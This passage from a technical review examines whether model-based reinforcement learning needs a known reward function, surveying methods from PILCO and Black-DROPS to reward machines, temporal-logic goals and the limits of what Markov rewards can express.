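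Polymenakos and colleagues acknowledge that reward design can be hard in general, but they found it "not too involved" for these environments, requiring no extensive parameter searches or careful manual tuning. This is fair evidence for the view that a known reward takes little effort to supply, but the benchmarks made the job easier because each one's original reward provided an independent check on the substitute. Someone designing a reward for a new machine has no such check unless they also write one.

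### One model, many goals

The ability to change the reward without new data became a central argument for model-based methods. Nagabandi, Kahn and colleagues demonstrated this in *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning* (2017), assuming access to the reward function. *A General Framework for Structured Learning of Mechanical Systems* (2019) explicitly makes the standard assumption that the dynamics are unknown and the reward function is known.

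Their method uses a neural network to predict how a simulated robot's state will change. At each step, the planner generates thousands of random action sequences, predicts where each would lead over the next 5 to 15 steps, and adds up the reward along each predicted path. The robot carries out the first action of the sequence with the highest total, and the planner starts again. Unlike PILCO, this planner does not need to calculate the reward's exact average or follow its slope.

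Nagabandi and colleagues trained one model per robot on purely random movements, then used the models to make a swimmer, a half-cheetah and a four-legged "ant" follow paths that a user specified after training, including curves and U-turns. The reward penalized distance from the path and encouraged progress along it, but contained no information about how to move the limbs. The ant's model used about 700,000 steps of data, while a model-free method needed about 5 million steps to teach the same robot to walk steadily in one direction.

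Changing the reward requires no new data only if the existing data cover the states that the new goal involves. To prepare the swimmer for arbitrary paths, the researchers had to start its training runs with it facing in all possible directions. Data gathered for one goal can be too narrow. *A General Framework for Structured Learning of Mechanical Systems* warns that a policy that greedily pursues its task may never visit some of the states needed for an accurate model.

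The choice of reward also affected how well the planner worked. The planner's short horizon hurt its performance on the benchmarks' standard rewards, which mainly reward speed. The one-legged hopper quickly learned to make two or three hops, but rewarding forward velocity was not enough to keep it upright for longer. Nagabandi and colleagues write that their results would have been better with a reward they designed themselves, such as one for following a straight line. An engineer who supplies a known reward may therefore have to tailor it to the planner as well as to the task.

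### From exact averages to sampled ones

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) combined this kind of planning with a model that, like PILCO's, represents uncertainty. Their method, PETS, trains five neural networks on different resamplings of the data. Each network outputs a mean and a variance, and disagreement between the networks indicates where data are scarce. To evaluate a sequence of actions, PETS simulates 20 possible paths, or particles, through these networks and averages their rewards.

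This removes PILCO's restriction on the form of the reward. For example, the cart's default rule can be written as a reward of 1 inside the limits and 0 outside. If 13 of the 20 particles are still inside the limits at some step, the estimated reward for that step is 0.65. The planner needs no integral or derivative, so the reward can be discontinuous. Black-DROPS avoids the restriction in a similar way. The reward must still be available at imagined states.

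Chua and colleagues count this separation as an advantage because a "reward-independent" dynamics model can generalize to new tasks in the same environment. On four simulated tasks, PETS matched the final performance of PPO, a leading model-free method, in fewer than 100 trials each. On the half-cheetah, it needed about 125 times fewer samples than PPO. Moment matching remained competitive on low-dimensional tasks but was unreliable on the half-cheetah. A Gaussian process method with moment matching did slightly better than PETS on the cart-pole but was too slow to run on the other three tasks. For complex machines, the method that treated the reward more flexibly also performed better.

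### The assumption in 2025 and 2026

Recent work still often assumes a known reward. *Learning More With Less* (2025), which applies model-based learning to robots that move around and handle objects, takes the reward function as given and learns the dynamics model from real-world data. *Time-Aware World Model for Adaptive Prediction and Control* (2025), however, learns a reward function along with the dynamics.

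In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) review research that combines machine learning with control theory, and compare families of methods by what each one learns and what prior knowledge it requires. They write that model-free reinforcement learning requires "generally little" prior knowledge, by which they mean the reward function and a definition of the states and actions. They list the same requirements for model-based reinforcement learning, which also learns the dynamics model. Counting a known reward function as little prior knowledge suggests how natural the assumption seems in this field. In their general statement of the control problem, however, they write that the objective, which encodes the desired task, may in practice be partially or entirely unknown, just like the system model.

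## The view that the reward can be sampled or fitted instead

Some researchers see the need for a known reward as a limitation of methods such as PILCO, not of model-based learning in general, and think better algorithms have made the assumption mostly unnecessary. PILCO restricts the form of the reward because it computes averages exactly. An algorithm that simulates possible futures instead, as PETS does, can use almost any reward formula, and if it also fits a reward model to the rewards it has received, it doesn't need a formula.

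### Rewards that lack the required form

Kupcsik, Deisenroth (one of PILCO's designers) and colleagues raised an early version of the objection in *Model-based Contextual Policy Search for Data-Efficient Generalization of Robot Skills* (2014). They wrote that the policy and reward forms required by existing model-based methods were "often unrealistic" for the skills they wanted robots to learn.

Their main example is a robot with four links that has to throw a ball at a target while keeping its balance. The target changes from one throw to the next. A natural reward depends on how close the ball ever comes to the target:

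$$R(\tau, s) = -\min_t \lVert b_t - s \rVert^2$$

Here $\tau$ is the whole throw, $b_t$ is the ball's position at time $t$, and $s$ is the target. If the ball passes 3, 1, 0.2 and 2 meters from the target at successive moments, the reward is −0.04. The negative sum of the squared distances would be −14.04, mostly because the ball starts far away, which no throw can avoid. PILCO sums an expected cost over the steps, so it cannot use the closest-approach reward as written.

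GPREPS, the method Kupcsik and colleagues propose, fits models of the robot and the ball and uses them to simulate throws. It computes the reward of each simulated throw, then shifts its policy toward the throwing parameters that earned high rewards. A limit on the size of each shift keeps the search near parameters for which it has data. In three simulated tasks and one experiment on a real robot, GPREPS needed up to a hundred times fewer robot trials than existing methods.

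This answers the objection about form, but the reward must still be known. GPREPS evaluates a reward formula on simulated throws, and someone has to write that formula.

### Black-DROPS, step by step

*Black-Box Data-efficient Policy Search for Robotics* (Chatzilygeroudis, Rama and colleagues, 2017) presents Black-DROPS, which can fit the reward as well as the dynamics.

1. The robot acts at random for one or more episodes. At every step, the algorithm records the state, the action, the next state and the reward.
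2. It fits one Gaussian process to each dimension of the change in state, and one more to the reward.
3. It proposes a batch of policies and simulates a single episode for each. At every simulated step, it draws the next state at random from the dynamics model's prediction and a reward from the reward model's prediction.
4. It ranks the policies by total simulated reward, proposes a new batch close to the best ones, and repeats.
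5. The robot runs the best policy for one episode. The algorithm adds the new data to the old and returns to step 2.

A single simulated episode gives only a rough estimate of a policy's expected return. Black-DROPS treats it as a noisy measurement,

$$G(\theta) = J(\theta) + N(\theta),$$

where $J(\theta)$ is the expected return of the policy with parameters $\theta$ and $N(\theta)$ is noise. The usual remedy is to simulate each policy many times and take the average. Black-DROPS mostly avoids this because its optimizer, CMA-ES, uses only the ranking. CMA-ES draws policies from a bell curve over the parameters, moves the center of the curve to the average of the best ones, and reshapes the curve to match their spread.

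If four policies have expected returns of 30, 28, 12 and 9, noise of a few points may swap the top two, but the best half of the batch still contains the same policies, so its average doesn't change. The algorithm simulates a few policies again to check how much the noise matters. If their ranks change too much, it spreads the next batch more widely so that the real differences between policies are easier to detect.

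The method assumes that the noise averages to zero. That is reasonable for the simulation's randomness, but a reward model can also be consistently wrong in one direction, and averaging does not remove that error. The later survey by Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues describes one way to address this. Wilson and colleagues used fitted dynamics and rewards only for a first estimate of each policy's return, then corrected the estimate with returns from real trials. This method learned several benchmark tasks in under ten episodes, but it suits only small state spaces and policies with few parameters.

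### What the Black-DROPS experiments tested

Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues ran Black-DROPS and PILCO 120 times each on two simulated tasks. The methods were about equally reliable on the cart-pole swing-up, where Black-DROPS succeeded in 93.3% of runs with a neural network policy and 90.8% with a Gaussian process policy, and PILCO succeeded in 92.5%. On a simpler task, swinging up a single pendulum, Black-DROPS succeeded in every run and PILCO in 89.2%.

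The data requirements were also similar. On the cart-pole, Black-DROPS needed about 20 seconds of experience to find a working policy and PILCO about 16, though Black-DROPS went on to find better policies. However, Black-DROPS required a lot of computation, taking around 25 minutes for eight episodes even on 12 processor cores.

The results on both tasks are good evidence that random simulation can replace exact averaging with little extra data. However, both tasks used PILCO's own saturating reward, so the results don't cover unusual rewards.

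The test of Black-DROPS with an unknown reward used a real robot arm with four joints, whose hand had to reach a certain position quickly. The algorithm observed the joint angles and received a reward at each step, but did not have the reward's formula. In ten runs, it found a working policy within five episodes, including the initial random one. Each episode lasted four seconds, with ten readings a second, so the algorithm had fitted its reward model to at most 200 reward values.

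For a task like this, fitting the reward adds little to the amount of data a robot needs. But the task was favorable, because the hidden reward was a saturating function of the distance to the goal, much like PILCO's, and Gaussian processes are well suited to smooth functions. More importantly, the researchers still computed the reward at every step from the positions of the hand and the goal, using a formula they withheld from the algorithm. The experiment therefore replaced a known formula with sampled rewards, but it provides no evidence about tasks whose reward nobody can compute.

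Withholding the formula also makes the goal harder to find. PILCO's cost function contains the target's location, so the planner can aim for it before any trial has come near. A reward model that uses a standard Gaussian process predicts values near zero far from its data. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, as they did here, zero is the worst possible score, so the model does not direct the search towards unexplored places. It can guide the arm to the goal only after some trial has earned a noticeable reward.

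### Gradients from simulated paths

Black-DROPS does not use gradients, which are useful when a policy has many parameters. Amadio, Dalla Libera and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Based Policy Search Using Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation with Real Systems Application*, kept gradients in their method, MC-PILCO, which normally simulates 400 paths, or particles, and averages the cost over them.

The obstacle is that each simulated step involves a random draw, and calculus can't differentiate a draw directly. MC-PILCO therefore rewrites the draw as

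$$x_{t+1} = \mu_{t+1} + L_{t+1}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\mu_{t+1}$ is the predicted mean, $L_{t+1}$ is the matrix version of the standard deviation, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise that does not depend on the policy. With the noise held fixed, a small change in the policy shifts the whole path smoothly, and the chain rule gives the effect on the cost. This "reparameterization trick" removes the need for a cost with an exact average. The cost still needs a useful slope, so a rule that pays 1 inside a limit and 0 outside remains unsuitable.

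Amadio and colleagues compared the three methods on the cart-pole swing-up in 50 runs of five trials each. Their results differ sharply from those of the earlier comparison.

| Test | PILCO | Black-DROPS | MC-PILCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 120 runs | 89.2% | 100% | not tested |
| Cart-pole, 120 runs | 92.5% | 90.8–93.3% | not tested |
| Cart-pole, 50 runs, after five 3-second trials | 42% | 86% | 100% |

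PILCO's success rate fell from 92.5% to 42%, probably in large part because the later test was harder. The later test stopped after five trials, while the 2017 comparison allowed up to 15 episodes. It also added measurement noise and counted a run as successful only if, for the whole final second, the pole stayed within 10 degrees of upright and the cart stayed within 10 centimeters of the target. The ranking within each test is more informative than the percentages.

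The experiments also show that researchers still have to design the reward when they use simulation. MC-PILCO learned better policies with a wide cost function than with a narrow one. Most runs with the wide cost learned to swing the pole up in a single oscillation, while none with the narrow cost did. Vanishing gradients probably explain the difference. PILCO and Black-DROPS, however, performed worse with wider costs, so the best cost function depended on the algorithm.

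Amadio and colleagues also used MC-PILCO on a real Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm with a pendulum at its end. They added a penalty for rotating the arm beyond 135 degrees, since this could damage the machine. MC-PILCO learned to swing the pendulum up in three to six trials, depending on the kind of Gaussian process. The researchers again wrote the cost formula by hand.

### When almost every sample is zero

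A reward model can't learn much from samples that are all the same. Suppose a robot's reward is how far it has opened a drawer. Every trial in which it misses the handle earns zero, so a model fitted to those trials predicts zero reward for every simulated policy. Kaushik, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2018) point out in *Multi-objective Model-based Policy Search for Data-efficient Learning with Sparse Rewards* that PILCO and Black-DROPS would have to open the drawer by chance before they could start learning how.

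Their algorithm, Multi-DEX, scores each simulated policy on three objectives:

- the total reward it should earn;
- its novelty, measured as the distance between its predicted path and the closest predicted path of a policy already tried;
- how certain the dynamics model is along the way.

The algorithm compares policies on each of the three objectives instead of combining them into one score. It keeps every policy that no other policy dominates, meaning that no alternative is at least as good on all three objectives and better on at least one. Suppose three policies are equally certain, with predicted rewards of 10, 4 and 3 and novelty scores of 1, 7 and 2. The algorithm discards the third policy, because the second has both a higher predicted reward and a higher novelty score, and keeps the other two. Of the remaining policies, it usually runs the one with the highest predicted reward,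 but sometimes picks one at random. When all the predicted rewards are equal, it favors policies that lead somewhere new.

Rare events also make model fitting harder. In one of the two test tasks, a simulated arm had to touch a blue region before a green goal gave any reward. At most one time step per episode recorded the contact, and an ordinary fit would tend to treat it as an outlier. Multi-DEX therefore trains on a balanced mixture of episodes with and without reward.

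The reward formula was hidden in this task, and Multi-DEX fitted the reward with a random forest, which averages many decision trees and handles sudden jumps well. Multi-DEX found good policies in fewer than 100 trials, or about seven minutes of experience. Black-DROPS had a median reward of almost zero, and the model-free methods did not match Multi-DEX within 2,500 trials.

In the other task, the arm had to open a drawer and return to its upright position. Although the algorithms had the reward formula, Black-DROPS learned only to open the drawer quickly, not to return. Multi-DEX learned the full task in about 200 trials. Some of the difficulty that people attribute to unknown rewards is therefore a difficulty of exploration, which a formula alone does not solve. Both tasks were simulations with a two-joint arm, so the evidence is weaker for more complex machines.

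In *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Through Optimistic Thompson Sampling*, Bayrooti, Ek and Prorok (2024) propose HOT-GP, an algorithm that explores by favoring outcomes that are both plausible and well rewarded. They note that several earlier optimistic methods assumed a known reward, which they consider impractical where rewards are changeable or subjective. HOT-GP fits the next state and the reward together, including the correlation between them. A planner that sampled the two separately could produce an outcome in which a car stays at the bottom of a hill but earns the reward for reaching the top. In their experiments, HOT-GP matched or improved on the data efficiency of existing methods on standard tasks and learned much faster when rewards were sparse.

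Bayrooti and colleagues call learning the reward "a straightforward remedy" for the difficulty of specifying it. That seems right when a program or instrument supplies the samples. If the reward is subjective, a person has to supply them, and the answers may be costly or inconsistent.

### Reward prediction inside MuZero, Dreamer and TD-MPC2

Several of the best-known systems that plan in learned models predict the reward as a matter of course. DeepMind's MuZero, from 2019, is a clear example. One neural network turns the current observation into a hidden state $h_0$, a list of numbers with no prescribed meaning. A second takes a hidden state and an action and returns the next hidden state together with a predicted reward:

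$$(h_{k+1},\ \hat r_{k+1}) = g(h_k, a_k).$$

A third network predicts the return from each hidden state and which actions are promising. During training, MuZero replays a sequence of real actions through the model, compares each predicted reward with the one the game gave, and adjusts all three networks together. To choose a move, it searches a tree of hidden states reached by possible action sequences.

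A handwritten reward formula would be of little use to MuZero's planner. The cart's reward rule takes a position and an angle as inputs, and MuZero's hidden state need not contain either. Such systems therefore rely on reward prediction to plan. Reward prediction also influences what the hidden state represents, since training favors information that helps predict rewards, returns and good moves.

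MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules to plan with, and set a record across 57 Atari games. In the board games, the only reward is the final result, so MuZero does not predict a reward at each step and learns to predict returns from that result.

Bayrooti and colleagues list Dreamer and TD-MPC among the other methods that use estimated rewards to evaluate actions. Dreamer trains its policy on long imagined sequences, with a reward predictor attached to the hidden state. Its third version, DreamerV3, learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples. TD-MPC2 looks only a few steps ahead and scores a sequence of actions by

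$$\sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k\, \hat r(h_k, a_k) + \gamma^H\, \hat q(h_H, a_H).$$

The last term estimates all the reward after step $H$, and the system learns it from real transitions, much as Q-learning does. The planner therefore relies on its step-by-step reward predictions for only a few steps. TD-MPC2 used the same training settings on 104 simulated control tasks.

Dreamer 4, from 2025, learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded play, without practicing in the game. Newt, a 2025 successor to TD-MPC2, trains one agent on 200 control tasks.

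These systems are strong evidence that planning in a learned model does not require a reward formula. But their rewards come mainly from games and simulators, where code computes the score. For example, DreamerV3's Minecraft agent earned a point for each of 12 milestones on the way to a diamond, and a designer had to choose those milestones.

### Training before there is a reward

Zero-shot reinforcement learning specifies the reward after training instead of fitting it during training. The agent first learns from recorded behavior with no rewards attached. Someone then supplies a reward function, and the agent produces a policy for it without further training. Researchers often call such agents behavioral foundation models.

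Many of them rely on successor features. A feature vector $\phi(s)$ describes each state with a few numbers. The successor features of a policy $\pi$ are the discounted totals of those numbers that the policy can expect to collect:

$$\psi^\pi(s, a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\middle|\, s, a, \pi\right].$$

If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, $r(s) = z^\top \phi(s)$, then the expected return is the same weighted sum of the successor features, $z^\top \psi^\pi(s,a)$.

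Suppose the cart task has two features, one that equals 1 when the pole is upright and one that equals 1 when the cart is near the middle. Policy A has successor features of 40 and 5, and policy B has 25 and 20. If the reward is one point per step for an upright pole, A is worth 40 and B is worth 25. If the reward also includes two points per step for a centered cart, A is worth 50 and B is worth 65. The agent can make this comparison for any weights on the features without new trials. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) describes an extension called generalized policy improvement, which uses a set of learned policies to build a better one for the new task.

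Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, explain the more general design. The agent learns a family of policies, one for each weight vector $z$, and trains each to be optimal for its own reward. Given a new reward, the agent finds the matching weights, usually by least squares, choosing the $z$ that minimizes the average of $(r(s) - z^\top\phi(s))^2$ over a set of states.

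Forward–backward representations learn the features as well. They start from the successor measure $M^\pi(s^+ \mid s,a)$, the discounted number of visits that a policy can expect to make to a future state $s^+$. Multiplying these visits by the reward at each state and adding them up gives the expected return. The method approximates the measure as a product of two learned vectors,

$$M^{\pi_z}(s^+ \mid s,a) \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s^+)\,\rho(s^+),$$

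where $\rho$ is how often each state appears in the data. The forward vector $F$ describes where a policy leads from the present state, and the backward vector $B$ describes the state it reaches. The expected return then becomes $F(s,a,z)^\top z_r$, with $z_r = \mathbb{E}_{\rho}[B(s)\,r(s)]$. To specify a task, it is therefore enough to average the backward vectors, weighted by reward.

Forward–backward methods depend on broad data. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, removed every leftward action from the recorded behavior in a maze. The standard method then overvalued the missing actions and failed to reach either of two goals. A more cautious version, which lowers the estimated value of actions absent from the data, reached both.

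### Rewards that the features cannot express

The guarantee behind these methods holds only if the learned features can express the new reward exactly. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the features cannot do this. Least squares then picks the expressible reward that is closest on average, which may rank the important states wrongly.

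For example, suppose 98 ordinary states have a reward of 0.1 and a single feature equal to 1, while two goal states have a reward of 1 and a feature equal to 0.5. The least-squares weight is about 0.11. The reconstructed reward is then 0.11 in the ordinary states and 0.055 in the goal states, so the agent avoids the goals. A weight of −0.1 would give much less accurate rewards, but the goal states would have the higher reward.

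Tu and colleagues prove that the return lost by using a reconstructed reward is at most

$$\lVert \Delta M \rVert_1 \cdot \lVert \Delta r \rVert_\infty.$$

The first factor measures how far the resulting policy's state visits differ from the optimal policy's, and the second is the largest error in the reconstructed reward at any state. A wrong reward therefore does no harm if it still leads to optimal behavior. Least squares reduces only the reward error, and it minimizes the average error rather than the maximum.

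Tu and colleagues' method, BLS, starts from the least-squares weights and adjusts them to widen the gap between high-reward and low-reward states, with a penalty for moving far from the original fit. It improved performance on 18 of 20 tasks in one set of simulated control problems and on 42 of 45 in another set that used a humanoid. On one maze task, it raised the success rate of forward–backward agents from 77.5% to 88.8%, but on another the average fell from 51.5% to 45.7%. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that they observed empirically, but did not prove, that preserving the ranking of rewards also preserves good behavior.

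### Learning from a few labels

Zero-shot agents train without a reward, but they normally need the reward's value at many states before they can choose a policy. Rupf and colleagues note that this requires either a formula for the reward or a substantial labeling effort. Most benchmarks are simulations, where a program can easily label a whole dataset, but judging success from a camera image is harder. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot, 2026) adds that when the reward is direct feedback from a user, nobody can generate the dataset in advance, and the agent has to discover the reward by acting.

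The method that Rupf and colleagues propose, OpTI-BFM, does this with an already trained agent. After each step, it updates its estimate $\hat z$ of the task weights from all the rewards received so far. It then chooses the policy with the highest value of

$$\psi(s_t, z)^\top \hat z + \beta\,\lVert \psi(s_t, z) \rVert_{V^{-1}}.$$

The first term is the policy's expected return under the current estimate. The second is a bonus for policies with features whose effect on reward is still uncertain, where $V$ summarizes the features already seen and $\beta$ scales the bonus. If the features can express the reward and the agent is well trained, the total loss from choosing suboptimal policies grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes.

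In simulated control tasks, OpTI-BFM identified the new reward within a few episodes. It eventually matched or exceeded the usual approach, which used far more labeled data. This is probably the most favorable case for replacing a formula with samples, because the agent has already done most of its learning. The agent still receives a reward at every step, and supplying those rewards could be a heavy burden for a person.

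Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Which Rewards Matter?*, ask which states to label when labels are expensive. In drug discovery, for example, a program can generate billions of candidate molecules, but testing one in a laboratory can take weeks and cost thousands of dollars. Their algorithm learns from recorded transitions and sets the missing rewards to zero or to the lowest possible reward. If all the true rewards are negative, filling in zeros makes the unlabeled states look better than any labeled one.

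The table gives average returns over 100 runs on four small tasks, by the share of states with a reward label. "Guided" selection begins with states that the current policy often visits, then gives more weight to states that lead to the most valuable state found so far. "Uniform" selection picks states at random.

| Task | Selection | 10% labeled | 50% labeled | 90% labeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
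| Graph | Guided | 3.2 | 7.7 | 8.0 |
| Graph | Uniform | 2.9 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Tree | Guided | 7.4 | 16.4 | 17.7 |
| Tree | Uniform | 5.7 | 13.2 | 17.7 |
| Cliff walk | Guided | −616.8 | −89.4 | −38.6 |
| Cliff walk | Uniform | −1,157.0 | −1,235.8 | −425.8 |
| Two rooms | Guided | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Two rooms | Uniform | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

In the graph and tree tasks, labeling half of the states was enough to reach over 90% of the best return if the algorithm chose those states well. On the cliff walk, random selection did no better with half of the states labeled than with a tenth. In the two-room task, random selection worked better than the guided method, because the recorded behavior seldom passed through the bottleneck between the rooms and the guided method tended to miss it.

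Chaudhari and colleagues also searched for the best possible sets of labels. These tended to include the goal, states along good routes and, where chance could push the agent off course, states from which it could recover. They also included any traps early. A procedure that added one state at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved the resulting policy, came close to the best set. It needed an evaluator that gave the true expected return of any policy. Outside a simulator, someone would have to run each policy and measure its return, which could take more work than collecting the labels it saved.

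## Rewards from written specifications and automatic checks

In most of the experiments described so far, the sampled rewards came from a program that someone had written. Supporters of formal specification think the reward should stay known, but that designers need either a better language for writing it or an automatic check that can judge the result. They think people can often say exactly what counts as success, but that assigning a number to every state is a poor way to say it. For example, "Fetch a coffee, then take it to the office without breaking anything" is a precise instruction, but it is awkward to write as a formula $r(s,a)$.

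### Reward machines

Toro Icarte and colleagues use the coffee task as their running example. A robot moves around a grid, and its state is its position. Some squares have a coffee machine, and one is the office. Entering the office should earn a reward only if the robot has already collected coffee. The robot's position doesn't show whether it has, so a reward function that depends only on position must give the same reward with or without the coffee.

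A reward machine adds the missing memory. It has a few states of its own, which correspond to stages of the task, and rules that determine which events move it between states and the reward for each move. A separate piece of code, the labelling function, identifies the events at every step.

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | Robot reaches a coffee machine | Has coffee | 0 |
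| No coffee | Robot breaks a decoration | End | 0 |
| No coffee | Anything else, including reaching the office | No coffee | 0 |
| Has coffee | Robot reaches the office, breaking nothing | End | 1 |
| Has coffee | Robot breaks a decoration | End | 0 |
| Has coffee | Anything else | Has coffee | 0 |

The reward depends on the robot's history, but if the state includes both the robot's position and the machine state, the reward depends only on the current state. Q-learning and other standard methods then work on this combined state.

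Much of the benefit comes from the fact that Toro Icarte and colleagues also let the learning algorithm read the machine. Suppose the robot enters the office without coffee and earns 0. From the sampled reward alone, the algorithm learns only that this move earned nothing. If it can also read the machine, it can work out that the same move would have earned 1 in the "has coffee" state and update its estimate for that state too. One real step can therefore update the estimates for every machine state. A planner can likewise run the machine along an imagined path, as long as its dynamics model predicts enough for the labelling function to detect the events.

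Reward machines can express any ordinary reward function with a single machine state. They can also express many reward functions that depend on history, but their memory is finite, so they can't express one that depends on an unlimited count, such as the number of times the robot has visited a room.

### When the event detector makes mistakes

The table is short because the labelling function handles perception. In a simulator, this function can look up the robot's square, but a real robot has to recognize a coffee machine with a sensor, and even a good sensor can leave a lot of uncertainty.

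Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, work through an example on a grid of 108 squares, two of which have coffee machines. The sensor detects 99% of real coffee machines and stays silent at 99% of other squares. If the robot visited every square once, it would expect 1.98 correct detections and 1.06 false alarms. After one detection, the probability that the robot is really at a coffee machine is therefore

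$$\frac{1.98}{1.98 + 1.06} \approx 0.65.$$

Their method, Prob-IRM, has the robot track a probability for each machine state. After that detection, it assigns about 0.65 to "has coffee" and 0.35 to "no coffee", and the policy takes these probabilities as input. The method also learns the machine's rules from experience. It samples possible event sequences from the noisy detections and searches for a small machine that separates successful episodes from failed and unfinished ones. It can leave unlikely sequences unexplained if accounting for them would make the machine too complicated.

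In three office tasks and three tasks with moving colored balls, Prob-IRM mostly matched an agent that had a correct handwritten machine, though it took longer to learn. An older method that treated every detection as true did well on most of the tasks when there was no noise, but much worse when there was. Long tasks remained difficult. When each detection had an 80% chance of being right, agents reliably learned to visit three places in order, started to struggle with four, and mostly failed with five. At that accuracy, five independent detections are all correct only about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$), so the learner sees few examples of success without detection errors.

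In one test, with noise on all the relevant sensors, the learned machine outperformed the handwritten one. Small false probabilities of having finished the task built up faster in the handwritten machine and could end episodes early. A logically correct specification can therefore work badly when its sensors are noisy.

Prob-IRM also assumes a reliable report of whether each episode succeeded, which Parac and colleagues suggest a human supervisor could provide. The method reduces the work of describing the stages of a task, but a person or program still has to recognize success.

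### Goals in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic is a more compact language that engineers originally developed for checking hardware and software. It describes whole sequences of states with a few operators. The most important are G ("always"), F ("eventually"), X ("at the next step") and U ("until"). Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, translate three standard control problems:

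- balancing a pole on a cart is G *up*: the pole is always up;
- driving a car up a hill is F *goal*: the car eventually reaches the goal;
- swinging up a pendulum is F G *up*: from some moment on, the pendulum stays up forever.

Every infinite sequence of states either satisfies such a formula or violates it, and the agent tries to maximize the probability of satisfying it. The designer doesn't have to choose a discount factor or weigh one reward against another.

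Yang and colleagues proved that specifying goals in temporal logic limits what a learning algorithm can guarantee. An algorithm has a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee if, with high probability, it finds a nearly optimal policy within a finite number of steps that can be calculated in advance. Algorithms that maximize discounted reward can have this guarantee. For temporal logic, it is possible only for formulas whose truth is settled within a fixed number of steps, such as "the pole is up now and at the next step". These formulas form the most restricted of the seven classes that logicians use, and none of the three control goals above belongs to it.

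The proof relies on pairs of environments that are hard to tell apart. In the simplest pair, the agent starts in a state $g$ and its goal is to eventually reach a state $h$. At each step, one action leads to $h$ with a small probability $p$ and otherwise leaves the agent in $g$. The other action leads to a trap with the same probability. The two environments differ only in which action can lead to $h$. An agent that always takes the right action reaches $h$ with probability 1, because it can keep trying forever, while an agent that always takes the wrong one never reaches it.

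The agent can tell the actions apart only after it has left $g$ at least once. The probability that this happens within $N$ steps is at most

$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

A thousand steps give a 63% chance when $p = 0.001$, but only a 0.1% chance when $p$ is one in a million. For any $N$ the algorithm chooses, $p$ can be so small that the algorithm almost certainly learns nothing and has to guess.

Discounting removes the problem by giving slow success almost no value. Suppose that reaching $h$ earns a reward of 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99. When $p$ is one in a million, the best policy's expected return is only about 0.0001, so a wrong guess reduces the expected return very little. Discounting makes the guarantee possible by changing the objective. An owner who wants the agent to reach $h$ eventually, however long it takes, would not consider the two policies almost equal.

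Designers can avoid the theorem in several ways. They can set a deadline, as Gymnasium does when it ends the cart task after 500 steps. They can supply extra knowledge about the environment. If $p$ is known to be at least 0.01, for example, a thousand steps are almost always enough. They can also replace the formula with a reward scheme that matches it only in a limit that no actual setting of the algorithm reaches. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) describes such schemes as proxies for the true goal. Even when the goal is written in logic, the reward derived from it may not have the same meaning. The same paper reports that an early translation from temporal logic into rewards, published in 2014, was not entirely correct, and that other researchers found counterexamples five years later.

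The theorem concerns guarantees that hold in every environment, and algorithms can still learn many of these goals in practice. A deadline is probably acceptable for most engineering tasks, so the theorem seems less limiting than its wording suggests.

### What a scalar reward can express

Both languages would be unnecessary if an ordinary reward function could express every task. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that all goals can be well thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested a version of this hypothesis in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, where the reward depends only on the current state and action (a Markov reward).

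"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" shows that when a designer defines a task as a set of acceptable policies, there is often no reward function that makes exactly those policies optimal. Suppose there are two states, each with actions 1 and 2, and the designer wants the agent to use each action in exactly one state. The acceptable policies are "1 then 2" and "2 then 1". If both are optimal, both actions must be optimal in each state, so "1 then 1" and "2 then 2" are optimal as well. For the same reason, no reward function can express the task "always move in the same direction" in a grid where the state is the agent's position.

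*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general rule that a set of policies can be the optimal set for some reward only if it consists of every policy that picks from a list of allowed actions in each state, including policies that pick at random. The actions allowed in one state can't depend on the action chosen in another. No reward function makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only best policy, because always playing rock would also be optimal.

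Abel and colleagues also found an efficient way to determine whether a reward exists. For each acceptable policy, and for each policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action, the algorithm computes the expected discounted number of visits to every state. A policy's return is the sum of these visits multiplied by the unknown rewards, so each requirement becomes a linear equation or inequality:

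$$\rho_{\text{good}} \cdot r \;\ge\; \rho_{\text{bad}} \cdot r + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\rho$ lists the visits and $r$ lists the rewards. The algorithm also requires all acceptable policies to have equal returns, and then maximizes $\varepsilon$. If the maximum is positive, it outputs the rewards. Otherwise, it reports that no such rewards exist.

When the researchers drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, nearly every setting they tried produced some inexpressible sets. Random sets may not be tasks that anybody wants, so this is weak evidence of how often designers run into the problem. The researchers also found that a task can be expressible in each of two environments separately, while no single reward function expresses it in both. This may matter more in practice, because a designer who doesn't know where the agent will operate may be unable to write one reward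 that works everywhere. The algorithm needs the environment's dynamics and a full list of acceptable policies, which is far more than designers usually have.

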